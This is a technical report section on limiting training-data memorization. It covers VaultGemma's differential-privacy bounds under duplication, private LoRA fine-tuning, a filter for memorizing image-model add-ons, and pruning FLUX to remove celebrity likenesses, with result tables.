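### Why repeated facts get less protection

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence at a time. If a phone number appears in 100 sequences, training limits the influence of each sequence, but all 100 change the weights in the same direction. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

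Exact copies have the same problem. Google drew some documents up to seven times when it assembled the training data, and the guarantee treats every copy as a separate sequence. For m copies of the same sequence, the standard bound replaces ε with m × ε:

| Copies | Largest increase in the chance of an outcome, ignoring δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times |
| 2 | 55 times |
| 3 | 403 times |
| 7 | 1.2 million times |

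These are upper limits, and the memorization test suggests that actual leakage was far lower. But a guarantee that allows a millionfold increase is of little use to the person whose data it covers. Deduplication is therefore part of the protection, because a developer who guarantees ε = 2 per sequence can guarantee it per document only if each document appears once and fits in one sequence.

Even perfect deduplication would miss a fact that is repeated in different words. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a person's data as a unit when the developer knows which records belong to that person. A hospital could do this with patient notes, but it would be much harder with web pages that mention many people.

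Repetition doesn't ensure that a privately trained model learns a fact. Ramesh and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them, even with 900 repetitions over the whole run. Private training can therefore keep a model from learning facts that its developer wants it to know.

Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes the open-source library that supplied parts of VaultGemma's training software. Other developers can use it too, so the computation required and the loss of model ability are probably bigger obstacles to differentially private training than software is.

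### Private fine-tuning and filtered add-ons for image models

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a failed attempt to train diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy. Fine-tuning with differential privacy has since proved more practical. Many people customise image models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that adjusts their effect. In 2025, Tsai and colleagues published a differentially private version of LoRA, which protects only the images used to train the add-on, not those used to train the original model.

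*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* compares private training with a filter for finished add-ons. The filter splits the add-on's effect on each layer into simple components. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input and changes the output in another direction. The program compares both with the main directions of the original model's weights:

score = cos²(angle for the input) × cos²(angle for the output)

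The filter is based on the idea that useful changes mostly reuse directions the model already has, while a memorized picture needs new ones. Each component gets a score, which is 0.56 if both angles are 30° and about 0.001 if both are 80°. The hard version removes components that score lower than random directions would on average, and the soft version multiplies each component by its score.

To cause memorization, the researchers repeated each of 50 pictures 50 times while training the add-ons. The table gives the results for celebrity portraits. Similarity is the average SSCD score between each generated picture and the matching repeated picture.

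| Method | Similarity, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Similarity, SDXL | Visual quality, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.84 | 5.46 |
| Differential privacy | 0.62 | 0.70 | 5.25 |
| Deduplication | 0.53 | 0.56 | 5.47 |
| Soft filter | 0.52 | 0.68 | 5.67 |
| Hard filter | 0.44 | 0.67 | 5.51 |

Deduplication worked better than differential privacy on both models, perhaps because differential privacy's guarantee covers a single example and each of these pictures had 50 copies. The filter worked about as well as deduplication or better on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but less well on SDXL. An average of 0.67 is still far above the usual threshold for template copies.

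The filter needs no training data or retraining, so a website that hosts add-ons could apply it to every upload. It can't remove anything the original model has memorized.

### Pruning a whole image model

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconsciously Forget*, edited FLUX by switching off parts of the network. They chose the parts using 256 neutral captions, with no list of people or pictures to forget. They aimed to switch off as much of the network as possible while keeping the images for those captions unchanged, and a single setting controlled the balance between these two goals.

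The researchers then requested pictures of 700 celebrities and used two other AI models, GPT-4o and LLaVA, to check whether the pictures still showed recognisable features. A lower FID is better.

| Version | Celebrities detected by GPT-4o | Celebrities detected by LLaVA | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX dev, original | 51.1% | 55.4% | 31.5 |
| FLUX schnell, original | 43.2% | 52.6% | 32.0 |
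| Medium pruning | 17.4% | 29.3% | 32.4 |
| Strong pruning | 5.3% | 23.3% | 38.9 |

Medium pruning removed many likenesses with little loss of quality. Strong pruning removed more but made ordinary pictures worse. After strong pruning, the two checkers also gave widely different estimates of how many likenesses remained. Further training after medium pruning improved FID to 31.8 and raised GPT-4o's detection rate only to 19.1%.

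These figures measure whether a celebrity is recognisable, not whether the model copied a training photograph. They also don't measure leakage of private individuals' pictures, which the checkers would not recognise. Because the program preserves only what is needed for the 256 neutral captions, it may remove harmless subjects that those captions don't cover.

*Finding Dori* (2025) argues that memorization in text-to-image models is not confined to a few places, whereas Jin and colleagues assume that a small part of the network is responsible for memorized content. After pruning had stopped a caption from producing a copied picture, small changes to the encoded caption could bring the picture back. Different encodings could also produce the same picture through different parts of the network. If so, pruning may remove one way of producing a stored image and leave others intact.

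The add-on filter's success doesn't settle the dispute, because a small add-on trained on heavily repeated pictures may store them in fewer places than a whole model would. The main tests of the filter and of Jin and colleagues' pruning also used ordinary prompts, so they could have missed copies that anyone with the weights could find by searching for unusual encodings. If the original model is already public, an attacker can also download it instead of the edited version.
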